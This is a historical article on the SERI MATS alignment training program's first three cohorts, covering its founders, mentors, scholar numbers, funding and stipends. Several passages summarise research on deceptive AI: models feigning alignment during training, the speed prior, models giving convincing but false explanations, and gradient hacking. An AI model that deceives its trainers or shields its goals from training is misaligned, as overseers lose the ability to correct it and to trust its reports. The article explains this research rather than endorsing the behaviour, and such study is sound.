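# The founding and early cohorts of SERI MATS, 2021–2023

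## What SERI MATS was and the field it entered

SERI MATS was a training program for people who wanted to work on AI alignment but had little or no experience researching it. Organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started it as a trial in late 2021 with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Participants, whom the organisers called scholars, received a stipend and worked under established researchers on problems that these mentors thought worth solving. The program ran again in summer 2022 and in the winter of 2022–23, by which time the organisers were advertising 17 mentors and two months of full-time research in Berkeley, California.

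### Alignment and alignment theory

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This takes research because designers can't directly build goals into a machine learning system. They train the system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score better against some objective, and this may not produce the goals they intended.

Hubinger had worked out one way for this to go wrong. Ryan Kidd, a physicist who joined the first cohort as a scholar and stayed on to run the program, retold the argument in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Training might produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, quite different from the training objective. A system clever enough to recognise that it is in training will give its trainers the outputs they want whatever its goal is, so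 many different goals are compatible with the same good scores. If that is right, designers can learn very little about the system's goal from its good behaviour in training.

Someone can make that argument, and look for holes in it, without using a computer, which is roughly what the program's founders meant by "alignment theory". When asked for a definition in December 2021, one of the organisers had no concrete one but described theory as work that would "reason about alignment from first principles" and not involve "running actual experiments". While an experimenter trains or probes a model and measures what happens, a theorist asks what would have to be true of any system of a certain kind, including kinds that nobody has built yet.

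Theory had an obvious appeal in 2021, since the systems people worried about didn't exist yet. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, was struck by how well the theorists had anticipated deceptive behaviour in AI without real systems to study. Kidd was less sure how well the old argument fitted the models of early 2026. They looked to him messy and "kludgy", more like collections of habits triggered by particular contexts than a single goal-seeker. He could think of few cases, if any, in which training alone had produced sustained and coherent deception, though he didn't rule out that it still would.

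The program soon went beyond theory. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reviewed the summer 2023 program, which directly followed the third cohort, and reported that a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of AI systems. A fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", where ML means machine learning. The organisers still put SERI, the initials of the program's Stanford host, before the name when they advertised the *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, but they had dropped it by the next call, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recorded its grants to the program in *MATS Research* (2024) under the name "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars".

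### The host and the reading group

SERI was about a year and a half old when the trial began. Stanford faculty and students had launched it on 15 May 2020 to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters on the scale of a worst-case pandemic or a nuclear war. Its student programs included undergraduate summer research, speaker events and a class on preventing human extinction taught by Professors Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards. On the podcast Into AI Safety in 2026, Kidd named Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang as the co-founders of MATS. A nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), helped them with the finances.

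The founders looked for their first scholars in AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that EA Cambridge ran in England as a series of reading and discussion groups, rather than among Stanford's undergraduates. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement concerned with finding the most effective ways to do good.) The course later grew into an organisation, BlueDot Impact, but in 2021 it was small, and according to Kidd all of the first scholars came from its first run. For the second and third cohorts, the organisers' ideal applicant knew alignment research about as well as someone who had completed the course.

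People who finished AGI Safety Fundamentals knew what the main problems were and who was working on them, but it was much less clear what they should do next. The SERI MATS founders wanted to make it easier to go from "having finished a reading group" to working on the problems as a part-time or full-time job. In the long run, they hoped for a self-sustaining community that would connect new theorists with mentors, specific problems and research organisations.

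What stood in the way? Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, their call for the second cohort, gave an optimistic answer. They believed that a large population of possible alignment researchers was being held up by "mundane barriers" and had no innate lack of talent. They listed four:

- no network through which to find a mentor;
- no peers to discuss research with;
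- no financial stability;
- a low tolerance for risk.

A program can help with every item on that list by introducing people to mentors, housing them together, and paying them for a fixed term so that trying the work is less risky. MATS went on to offer roughly this combination.

The founders gave no figures for this diagnosis, which was a convenient one for people starting a program. Later evidence only partly supports it. When Rocket and colleagues asked scholars in summer 2023 what they might have done that summer without MATS, half selected independent research, so many had some way into the field without the program. The founders had also left out some obstacles. Three quarters of the 2023 scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to an alignment career when the program ended. Newcomers also needed job openings, even if they had a mentor, friends and a stipend. Kidd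 remembers that in summer 2022, during the second cohort, everyone in the field came to the San Francisco Bay Area and very few found work there, which he thought was about two years too soon.

*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022), the organisers' call for the third cohort, gave thirteen organisations as examples of where scholars might work afterwards, from OpenAI and DeepMind to very small nonprofits. The alternatives were academic research or a grant to continue independent research.

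### Why apprenticeship

The organisers decided not to rely on a longer course to close the gap, partly because of the state of the field. Alignment research was, in their word, "pre-paradigmatic", with several promising agendas and no settled agreement on which was right. The organisers concluded that they should back many agendas at once to "decorrelate failure", so that if one line of research turned out to rest on a mistake, the others would not necessarily fail too.

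This made the field hard to teach through a course. A curriculum works best where a field agrees on what beginners should know, but here much of the useful knowledge was held by the few people pursuing each agenda. Kidd has since spoken of "illegible knowledge" that never gets published, partly because people won't put their frank opinions in writing. He was arguing for shared offices, but the point also applies to mentors. According to the 2022 call, working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn to do alignment theory, and reading a curriculum alone was worse for many people.

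Mentors were also meant to benefit. Scholars could act as research assistants, and for the first few months the organisers preferred them to work on the mentor's agenda before pursuing their own. This also gave beginners a problem that at least one experienced person thought was worth working on.

This arrangement meant the program could grow no faster than its supply of mentors. Kidd and colleagues named mentor time as their limiting constraint, and several of their choices follow from it. They let mentors shape the program to their own preferences and leave whenever they liked. They would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admitting a weak one. They also hoped scholars would eventually develop their own research agendas and become mentors, the only part of the plan that would increase the supply of mentor time.

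The organisers presented the case for apprenticeship as a set of beliefs, and they had no comparison between people who had mentors and people who had only read. What scholars said afterwards is mildly encouraging. Of those in the summer 2023 program, 61% told Rocket and colleagues that at least half of the value of MATS had come from their mentor. But when MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, while 72% said the same of mentorship. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and people's opinions of their own training are weak evidence that it worked. Still, the higher figure for peers isn't very surprising, because the plan for the third cohort was for mentors to meet scholars for only one or two hours in a forty-hour working week, so scholars would spend far more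 time with each other than with their mentors.

### The three cohorts

The dates and most of the mentors' names come from the organisers' advance announcements and may differ from what happened. Lee Sharkey, for instance, was not among the 17 mentors announced for the third cohort, but Rocket and colleagues count him among those who returned from it.

| Cohort | Dates | Mentors | Scholars | Place | Phases |
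|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (winter 2021–22, the pilot) | Trial from about late October to December 2021; research afterwards | Evan Hubinger | 5 (Kidd's recollection) | Trial online; the organisers also provided an office and housing during the program | Six-week part-time trial; two months of research |
| Second (summer 2022) | 6 June to 16 September 2022 | Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao, Alex Gray, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth | About 30 (Kidd's recollection) | Online, then Berkeley | Four weeks of part-time training; two-week research sprint to test the fit with a mentor; eight-week research phase |
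| Third (winter 2022–23) | 7 November 2022 to 24 February 2023, then extensions | 17 announced, among them Hubinger, Wentworth, Neel Nanda and Alex Turner; also Lee Sharkey | Roughly 55 to 62 (arithmetic from later totals and Kidd's recollections) | Online, then Berkeley; London possible for extensions | Six weeks of part-time training; eight-week research phase; two-month extensions for some |

Sources differ on the size of the first cohort. Kidd, who was in it, gave the number as five in 2024 and again in 2026, but the episode notes to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* mention growth "from 15 scholars". The two figures probably count different stages, with about 15 people starting the trial and five going on to the research. The organisers expected 10 to 15 posts from the trial, one from each participant, and Hubinger then decided which of the writers would continue.

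On Into AI Safety, Kidd said "we had 30 participants" while explaining how he had picked mentors for the second cohort, so that was the size of that cohort. He then said "We got funding for 60" without specifying which cohort he meant. He probably meant the third, but the summer 2023 program had exactly 60 scholars, so he may have confused the two.

Later totals support the natural reading. By June 2024, after five programs, Kidd counted 213 scholars. Subtracting the 60 from summer 2023 and the 63 whom Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported for the next program leaves 90 for the first three cohorts. The first had 5 and the second had 30, so the third had 55. The alumni survey gives a second estimate. Its 72 respondents made up 46% of the alumni of the first four programs, which implies about 157 alumni. Subtracting the first, second and summer 2023 cohorts leaves about 62 for the third.

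Both estimates rely on Kidd's memory for the sizes of the two earlier cohorts. If the 213 counts each person only once, any returning scholars would lower the first estimate. If the first cohort had 15 scholars, the third cohort comes out ten smaller, but still well above the 30 of the previous summer.

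## The first cohort, one mentor and a paid trial

For the pilot, the organisers asked discussion group leaders in AGI Safety Fundamentals which participants looked promising, then interviewed those participants. Those who passed the interview began a six-week trial in autumn 2021. They were paid for ten hours of work a week, with support from an Open Philanthropy grant. Open applications began in 2022.

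*ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, the organisers' announcement of December 2021, set out what happened next:

1. The scholars read through a list of research that Hubinger had drawn up.
2. Hubinger picked a set of existing research posts, and each scholar signed up for one of them.
3. Each scholar wrote a distillation, a new post that explained the old one and extended it.
4. Hubinger judged the distillations and decided who would go on to the next stage.
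5. The people he chose spent two months on a problem from his list of open subproblems, alone or in a team.

If their research was good, again in Hubinger's judgement, the organisers hoped to fund a further round.

Nominations suited a small program because group leaders had heard participants discuss alignment week after week, and so knew more about them than an application form could show. But the course was fairly light. In one version, *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, the core readings for the first week took about 80 minutes. Someone could do well in the discussions without ever having worked through a difficult argument alone, so the organisers needed a harder test.

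Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on risks from AI, he divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained model to pursue that objective and not some other one. He was best known for his work on the inner problem, and in particular on "mesa-optimizers", models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. ("Mesa" is Greek for "below", as opposed to "meta", "above": the training process is one optimiser and the model it produces is another one underneath.)

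The reading list, the posts, the verdicts and the subproblems all came from Hubinger. This made the trial coherent, but it would also tend to select people who were good at his kind of alignment research. The organisers later hoped to back many agendas, which was not possible with one mentor. They did allow another researcher to offer to mentor a scholar whose post that researcher liked, provided Hubinger knew the researcher.

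### Why a distillation can serve as a test

To explain an argument to strangers, a writer has to supply the steps that the original author skipped and find examples that fit, which is hard to do without understanding the argument. If the writer has misunderstood it, readers can find the mistake by comparing the new post with the old one, and the original author may object in the comments. Extending the argument is harder, because the writer needs to see where it might fail.

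The test also took little of Hubinger's time, because he already knew the source material and could judge a post much faster than he could supervise a research project. A scholar who went no further would still have written something useful for other newcomers.

A distillation shows much less about whether someone can do original research. Hubinger had chosen the posts, so no scholar had to find a question worth asking. The trial took about 60 hours, including the reading, so no one could spend weeks on an idea that didn't work and then have to decide whether to drop it. Leon Lang, a scholar in the third cohort, later contrasted the program's short mentorships with a PhD's several years of supervision, and thought those years were probably often necessary for developing good research taste. If he is right, even the two months of research that followed the trial were too short to show whether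 someone had it.

Hubinger was also judging work he had helped with, since the scholars wrote their posts under his "direct guidance". That made the posts a poor test of unaided ability, but seeing what people could do with his help was useful for deciding whom to supervise for another two months.

### The posts of December 2021

The organisers began publishing the distillations on 7 December on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers post and discuss their work. They planned to put up a couple each day until 17 December. At least seven of the expected 10 to 15 appeared:

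- Berg (2021), in *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*, took up Steven Byrnes's proposal to build into AI some version of the brain algorithms behind human social instincts.
- Ryan Kidd, in *Introduction to inaccessible information*, explained Paul Christiano's account of things that a model knows and people can't get at.
- Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, examined an argument of Hubinger's about whether favouring fast models would prevent deception.
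- *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* dealt with John Wentworth's conjecture that very different minds will arrive at the same basic concepts.
- One scholar explained the experiments of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, on AI systems that change the data they will receive later.
- Another wrote about "gradient hacking", in which a model influences its own training.
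- A third started from Richard Ngo's *Shaping Safer Goals*, a series on how training might shape an AI's motivations.

The organisers invited readers to upvote or comment, as a second opinion alongside Hubinger's. The votes are a weak guide to quality. Berg's post has a score of 66 and Carauleanu's only 14, but Carauleanu's drew a comment from Christiano, who had posed the question it addressed. The posts also varied widely in length, with LessWrong estimating a reading time of 28 minutes for Berg's and 6 for Carauleanu's.

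### Carauleanu on the speed prior

When several models would score equally well in training, the training method's biases, which researchers call priors, help determine which one it produces. A simplicity prior favours models with short descriptions, and a speed prior favours models that need little computation, though the formal version that Carauleanu used also favours short descriptions.

Christiano had argued that a simplicity prior could produce deceptive models if the models were capable enough. A deceptive model can have a very simple goal of its own, whereas an aligned model has to contain the more complicated goal its designers intended. He left open whether a speed prior would do better. It might, because a deceptive model has to work out whether it is still in training before it acts, which takes computation that an honest model doesn't need.

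Hubinger had given a pessimistic answer in terms of minimal circuits, which Carauleanu asked readers to think of as the fastest programs for a given set of tasks. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the set of tasks is broad enough, the fastest solution may be a program that learns how to do each task when it needs to. This is called meta-learning.
2. The speed prior favours the program that learns fastest, but this program may learn a slow model. In the same way, the quickest way to write a program may not give you a quick program.
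3. The slow model might therefore have time for deception, even though nothing in the tasks requires any.

Carauleanu added two ways in which this could be wrong. One is an objection to the first step, that the fastest program might store every answer in a giant lookup table instead of learning. He replied that the table's length grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the time needed to find an entry grows with the logarithm of that number. He estimated that the length of a meta-learning program would grow only logarithmically, and that its running time would eventually grow at about the same rate as the table's. If the two are about equally fast in the limit, the speed prior favours the meta-learning program because it is shorter. But he noticed that a compressed lookup table might be shorter still, and left this for further investigation.

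The other objection is that the speed prior might also constrain the second model. Suppose designers add a penalty for slow computation to the loss, the number that training reduces. Training can adjust the inner model along with everything else, so a slow inner model would raise the loss and training would favor a faster one. This seems the more practical objection, since designers can choose how to apply the penalty, but none of the commenters discussed it.

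They concentrated on the lookup table. A commenter writing as gwern thought that compressing the table would lead back to Hubinger's worry. An ordinary compression program can't do much with petabytes of chess endgame tables, but a program of a few kilobytes can compute them from scratch, so a very well compressed table starts to look like an inner algorithm. Leo Gao, who became a mentor in the second cohort, pointed out that a hash table can fetch any entry in constant time, which makes it less clear that meta-learning could be faster. Carauleanu answered that a fixed-length hash eventually gives two entries the same address, and that the rehashing needed to avoid this makes lookup time logarithmic again in the limit.

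Christiano raised the most serious objection. He wrote that minimal circuits are "not quite the same as fastest programs". A program can memorise a huge table and use only the part it needs, but a circuit can't. Christiano agreed that for such programs a table is always faster than meta-learning. The gloss that made Hubinger's argument easy to follow had therefore changed what it was about, since its first step might hold for circuits but fail for programs judged purely on speed. Counting description length as well could fix this, but someone would then have to specify how to trade length against time. Hubinger's conclusion may well be right, but its proof depends on a definition of "fast" that nobody had settled.

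Carauleanu claimed that many people believed a speed prior was a very good candidate for preventing deception. One commenter asked who had said so, but nobody replied. At least four later posts link to Carauleanu's post, including *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, which another scholar wrote with Hubinger as mentor. That scholar warned that many arguments in this area still lacked proofs that could be formalised.

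### Kidd on inaccessible information

Christiano illustrated his idea with a model that predicts what someone called Alice will say next. People can check the prediction by listening to her. To predict her well, the model may have developed a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but people have no comparable way to check that, so it's hard to train the model to report it. Kidd defined inaccessible information, roughly, as any information a model has that an outsider can't reliably learn.

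One obvious remedy is to train the model to explain its outputs and have a person reward good explanations, but that person may be unable to tell a true explanation from a false one that sounds convincing. Both then earn the same reward, and the model may learn to give whichever explanation is most convincing, which Kidd called the "instrumental policy".

Kidd gave two reasons why training might favour this habit over honesty. First, the habit is simpler, because a powerful model can already work out what people will find convincing, whereas an honest one needs extra machinery to translate its internal workings into human terms. Second, a true explanation can look wrong. Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream, because it has learned that he refuses it every third day. "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold" sounds like a better explanation, although the model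 did not use the weather.

Even an honest model might fail to convey what it knows. Kidd imagined a model that knows Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots. If people have no concept of such nanobots, the model may say what a person would say after seeing her cough, that Alice is sick. Christiano had suggested that this might not matter much, as long as people could still see the consequences of the AI's actions and the AI could compete with others. On that view, an AI could protect people from the nanobots without being able to explain them.

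Kidd's main addition was to apply the idea to a new case. MIRI had just announced its Visible Thoughts Project, which would collect human-written explanations of the moves in a text adventure and train an AI "dungeon master" to produce such explanations itself. Kidd doubted that the AI's explanations would necessarily be true. The AI might treat its readers as players in another story, in the role of "AI inspectors", and write whatever made that story convincing. He also considered whether designers could do without all this information if they had other guarantees that a model was safe, and observed that such guarantees would probably fall short of certainty, perhaps at 99%. He concluded that the practicality of aligning AI built with existing methods depends crucially on whether people can solve the problem at all.

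The comments were friendlier and less searching than Carauleanu's. One reader felt that the examples were a slight cheat, because anyone who can name the missing information has already fitted it into a human way of seeing the world. This reader thought the first step should be to design a system that represents what we want it to represent. Another asked how anyone could verify that an explanation was true. They wondered about making a model explain each change to its policy before adopting it, but then saw that this too could produce explanations that sounded great and meant nothing.

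Nobody found a mistake in Kidd's account of Christiano's argument, so on this evidence the post easily shows an ability to understand and explain an idea. It's harder to say how far it shows an ability to extend one, since the dungeon master applies the argument to a new case without changing it.

### What the other scholars added

Byrnes, the original author, strongly endorsed Berg's post and then corrected some of it. Berg had described empathy as coming to feel what someone else feels, but Byrnes pointed out that a person who sees someone sad may feel schadenfreude instead, and that he didn't know how the brain decides between the two. Hubinger also commented publicly. He expected an AI to acquire an understanding of people's thoughts and feelings "for free", because it would need one to predict them. It wouldn't need to share those feelings to make predictions, so he saw a better case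 for studying how humans come to share them, and Berg agreed.

The post on natural abstractions extends an idea in a different way, by collecting the evidence for and against it. Wentworth had hypothesised that a fairly small number of useful concepts can summarise the world, and that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will converge on them. A commenter on Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* had objected that human cultures and academic fields already use different concepts, even though human brains are nearly identical. The scholar developed this objection using the example of Polynesian sailors, whose navigation concepts a modern sailor would struggle to understand, and offered a partial answer. There might be no single natural set of concepts, but the number of useful sets could still be small enough for an AI to find ours.

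The scholar also noticed that if human goals are natural concepts, they will be easier for a model to learn and pursue. But it will also be easier for the model to learn what its trainers are looking for, which it would need in order to deceive them.

The scholar who wrote about Krueger and colleagues' work had experimental results to interpret. In one experiment, an AI agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gained it half a point in the current round but lost it a full point in the next. An agent trained to ignore future rewards should therefore defect every time, and with a standard learning algorithm it did. But when the researchers trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the agents learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for later reward, although nobody had changed the agents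 themselves.

The scholar took the mathematics a little further. If the agent defects with probability *p*, its long-run average reward is −*p*/2, so reducing *p* by a given amount raises that reward equally, whatever *p* is at the time. Short-term reward favors defection, and the scholar reasoned that the stronger incentive would stay stronger until the agent nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. An average cooperation rate of one half would then mean a mixture of agents of each kind. Krueger and colleagues hadn't reported whether this was so, and the scholar asked for an experiment to check. Unlike most of the other posts, this one made a prediction that someone could test.

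The post on gradient hacking argued that a model could protect a goal of its own from training only if its ability to do so was so closely tied to its general competence that removing one would damage the other. A reader asked whether the proposed examples would work in a toy neural network, or whether training would get around them. An experiment might have settled that, but the organisers had set up the program for theory.

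### After the trial

On the Into AI Safety podcast, Kidd recalled the pilot as fairly informal. If the organisers got all the posts they expected, the five scholars he remembers were between a third and a half of the writers. Hubinger must have rejected some of the others, since the purpose of the trial was selection, but nobody has said how many. Some scholars may also have withdrawn or never finished a post, so it isn't clear how many were rejected and how many dropped out.

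Little is known about what the five produced. Kidd has described the projects only by their length. Berg's online profile lists "SERI MATS '21" and later writing on "prosocial brain algorithms" that clearly continues the subject of his distillation, but he doesn't credit that writing to the program in the profile. The natural abstractions post thanks Oliver Sourbut for feedback. He wrote in 2022 that he had until recently been doing "occasional AI alignment research with SERI", but named no results. Any publication is therefore hard to tie to the two-month phase, and the distillations remain the best evidence of what the first cohort could do.

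The organisers had promised to post their takeaways a week or two after the last distillation. They also offered to write about how they had created MATS if people were interested, and at least one reader said they were. It isn't clear that either post appeared. Most of what is known about the program's creation comes from Kidd, who visited Berkeley during the pilot, met the organisers and gave them recommendations for running the program. In response, they invited him to help run the next one.

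## Funding, legal hosts and the change of leadership

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy made three grants totalling $195,000 to pay for the pilot. By April 2023 it had put another $5.3 million into the second and third cohorts. All of this money went to three outside organisations (BERI, AI Safety Support and Conjecture) rather than to SERI itself.

The largest award was $2,047,268 to BERI. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* dates it to November 2022. Two smaller awards, Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* and *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, let some scholars continue their research in London.

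The other early funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants, often to individuals. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, the fund's report on sixteen months of grants, listed three for running the program. (This Zhang is Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the fund, not Oliver Zhang, who co-founded MATS.)

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
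| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $195,000 | First cohort |
| February 2022 | LTFF | Oliver Zhang | $3,600 | Running the program with Hubinger |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| June 2022 | LTFF | Victor Warlop | $316,000 | Second cohort |
| June 2022 | LTFF | Victor Warlop | $27,000 | Managing the first two cohorts |
| October 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension, apparently for the second cohort |
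| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension for the third cohort |

Open Philanthropy updated the figure for April 2022 in January 2023, so the organisers may have started the second cohort expecting a different sum.

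Open Philanthropy's grants total $5,490,775 and the LTFF's $346,600, so Open Philanthropy gave about 94% of the combined amount. Its real share was higher, because it also provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. This dependence gave Open Philanthropy some influence. Kidd recalled on Into AI Safety that in the early days there was much more "back and forth" with its grant managers about the kinds of research they wanted to support. He tried to work out how they made decisions, and later formed a mentor selection committee of the experts they would consult.

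### Why outside organisations held the money

Kidd and colleagues told applicants to the third cohort that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding", but didn't say why. SERI did have money from Open Philanthropy, which made it separate grants of $630,000 and $1.5 million. The difficulty was more likely in paying people through Stanford, especially because the program recruited well beyond the university.

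BERI specialised in this sort of problem. According to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it is a public charity that gives free services to university research groups working to reduce existential risk. In a later grant description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*, Open Philanthropy described these services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

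SERI had used the same route before. In March 2021, about seven months before the pilot, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $210,000 for stipends in SERI's summer research fellowships, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The MATS founders therefore didn't need to set up their own legal entity to get started. By the third cohort, the organisers were calling MATS a joint initiative of SERI and BERI.

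AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helps people enter the field, received its first MATS grants for the third cohort. The clearest account of its role comes from a year later. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, explains that AI Safety Support offered scholars their stipends, while MATS provided offices and housing and reimbursed travel and computing costs.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also supported the third cohort. The organisers didn't say how, but Lightcone ran an office for related organisations, so it may well have provided workspace.

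Conjecture, an AI safety company, used its Open Philanthropy money to provide SERI MATS with London office space and operations support. Caleb Parikh, an LTFF manager, cited this help as a reason to trust Conjecture to run a workshop competently, although he had concerns about its chief executive. The organisers also listed Conjecture as a place where scholars might later work, so it stood to gain from meeting them.

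The balance between the hosts soon changed. For the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support and only $428,942 to BERI. Its later grants, including two totalling $3,382,029, went directly to MATS Research, the program's own organisation.

### What each place cost

Divided among the second cohort's 30 participants, the April 2022 grant comes to about $33,600 each, not counting any stipends paid by others. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organisers promised to cover all expenses, including accommodation, office space and networking events. They also offered $6,000 for completing the training and research sprint and $16,000 at the end of the program.

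It isn't clear who paid all of those stipends. Paying thirty people the full $22,000 would have cost $660,000, more than twice the LTFF's $316,000. If BERI's grant made up the difference, that left only about $22,100 per participant for everything else. If some participants dropped out after the sprint, the difference was smaller.

The split is easier to guess for the third cohort. BERI's grant probably paid for running the program and AI Safety Support's for the scholars. The cohort had 55 to 62 scholars, so BERI's grant comes to between $33,000 and $37,200 per scholar, close to the figure for the previous summer. AI Safety Support's comes to between $24,800 and $28,000 per scholar, slightly more than one full stipend.

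However, the October 2022 call named the LTFF as the source of the stipends, again $6,000 and $16,000. Paying 55 scholars in full would have cost the fund $1.21 million. Bergal and colleagues list no further grant to the program between July 2022 and March 2023. They left out 52 grantees who had asked for privacy, but those grantees received only $1.41 million in total. Perhaps the organisers expected LTFF money when they made the offer and then found another way to pay.

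### Fifty dollars an hour

A $16,000 stipend over eight 40-hour weeks works out to $50 an hour. The third cohort's online training paid $6,000 for 60 to 120 hours, or $50 to $100 an hour.

This was enough money to help with financial stability, one of the four barriers the organisers had named. But the second cohort's $16,000 was due at the end of the program, so a scholar without savings would have had to live on the first $6,000 over the summer, though accommodation was covered.

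In the fund's 2023 report, Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, wrote that he started from pay 30% below what someone could earn in industry. He wanted to avoid losing talented people to companies, but also attracting people who expected easy money and little supervision. He thought self-employed researchers needed roughly 20–40% more than employees because they had to cover things like health insurance themselves. By these standards, a generous stipend for a beginner was not obviously extravagant, though a beginner with no research record might not have had a high industry salary to give up.

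MATS later cut its pay to $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 in winter 2023–24, so the equivalent of the original $16,000 fell to $12,800 and then $9,600. Rocket and colleagues based the second cut on a survey of alumni. The lowest rate alumni would have accepted averaged $13.50 an hour, or $21.79 excluding the 35% who would have come for nothing. A rate of $30 would have satisfied 85% of those surveyed.

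These answers probably understate what applicants needed. The alumni already knew what the program was worth to them, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had stayed away because of the pay. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged both problems, and had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. One graduate who would have come unpaid still thought the stipend was a sign of a serious program.

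The lower stipend was meant to stretch a fixed budget to more people. Rocket and colleagues estimated that it let them accept about 18 more scholars. But saving $10 an hour on each of 63 scholars over eight weeks frees up about $202,000, or $11,200 for each extra scholar, which is little more than the new stipend. Unless the estimate also includes savings from later months, it seems to leave out most of the cost of housing and supporting the extra scholars.

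The same calculation gives a more modest result for the third cohort. Paying $30 an hour during the research phase would have saved the organisers between $352,000 and $397,000, enough for about seven or eight more scholars once the other costs of each place are included. The early stipends were probably higher than most participants needed, but reducing them would not have made the program much larger.

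### From the founders to Kidd and Smith

Oliver Zhang, Hubinger and Victor Warlop signed *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* in December 2021. Zhang and Warlop had already worked on hackathons and summer research programs for SERI. The LTFF paid them small amounts for running MATS. It awarded Warlop's $27,000 retroactively, so he had presumably done some of the work before he knew he would be paid.

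Kidd had run an effective altruism group at his university in Australia for three or four years. He enjoyed working with people and wanted to do more of it than research allowed. By the second cohort he had moved from scholar to organiser, and his name came first on the call of 27 April 2022, ahead of Warlop's and Zhang's.

Zhang then left to found the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Kidd and colleagues published the next call on 8 October, with Christian Smith listed in place of Zhang. Smith had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and organised educational programs. Kidd remembers Warlop staying on to help run one program, and the October call lists Warlop, so he was still involved when applications for the third cohort opened.

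Within a year of the trial's start, one founder had left and a former scholar was helping to lead the program. Hubinger remained as a mentor, and Hendrycks became one for the third cohort. Kidd and Smith have run MATS ever since.

MATS now describes Kidd as its chief executive, president and co-founder, and Smith as its chief operating officer and co-founder. Neither started the 2021 trial, and Kidd himself has called Zhang and Warlop the co-founders. The titles make sense if they refer to the independent organisation that grew out of the SERI program.

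### FTX

Kidd called the summer of 2022 the "summer of love", a time when everyone seemed to be getting their projects funded. Much of the new money came from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a foundation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund launched in February 2022, made around $100 million in grants, and shut down in November when FTX collapsed, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

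In 2026 Kidd said that MATS "never took any FTX funding", and the available grant records support this. The known grants for the first three cohorts came from Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, and the Future Fund's published grants up to July 2022 included none to SERI MATS. A later or unpublished grant is still possible, but there is no obvious gap in the program's budget that one would explain.

The program's partners did take FTX money. The Future Fund gave BERI $100,000 towards a second operations employee, AI Safety Support $200,000 for general work, and Lightcone $2 million. BERI's new employee was meant to support university groups, so FTX may have paid indirectly for some of the help MATS received. Kidd's statement is about money given to the program itself, and seems to be correct.

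Other training projects were more exposed to the Future Fund's closure. The fund had given AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on research projects, $290,000 towards its directors' salaries and a physical camp. It had also put $490,000 into a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. Projects like these lost a funder they might have asked to pay for their next round. In December the LTFF gave AI Safety Camp $72,500 for participants' stipends, but the program was virtual.

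FTX was also trying to recover some of its past payments, which worried groups that had already received their money. The notes to Kidd's interview link to a press report that FTX was looking into $6.5 million paid to one AI safety group.

Open Philanthropy, MATS's main funder, made its largest grant to the program in the month FTX collapsed. Scholars' funding after the program was less secure. In October the organisers had suggested that they might later apply to the LTFF or the FTX Future Fund as independent researchers. By the end of November, while the third cohort was still in training, only the LTFF remained an option.

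LTFF grants were also becoming harder to get. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less funding was available for such projects, and estimated that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would not have met the new standard. By summer 2023 it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that did meet it. Habryka was considering much lower stipends so that projects could cope better with funding shocks, though he worried about losing talented people.

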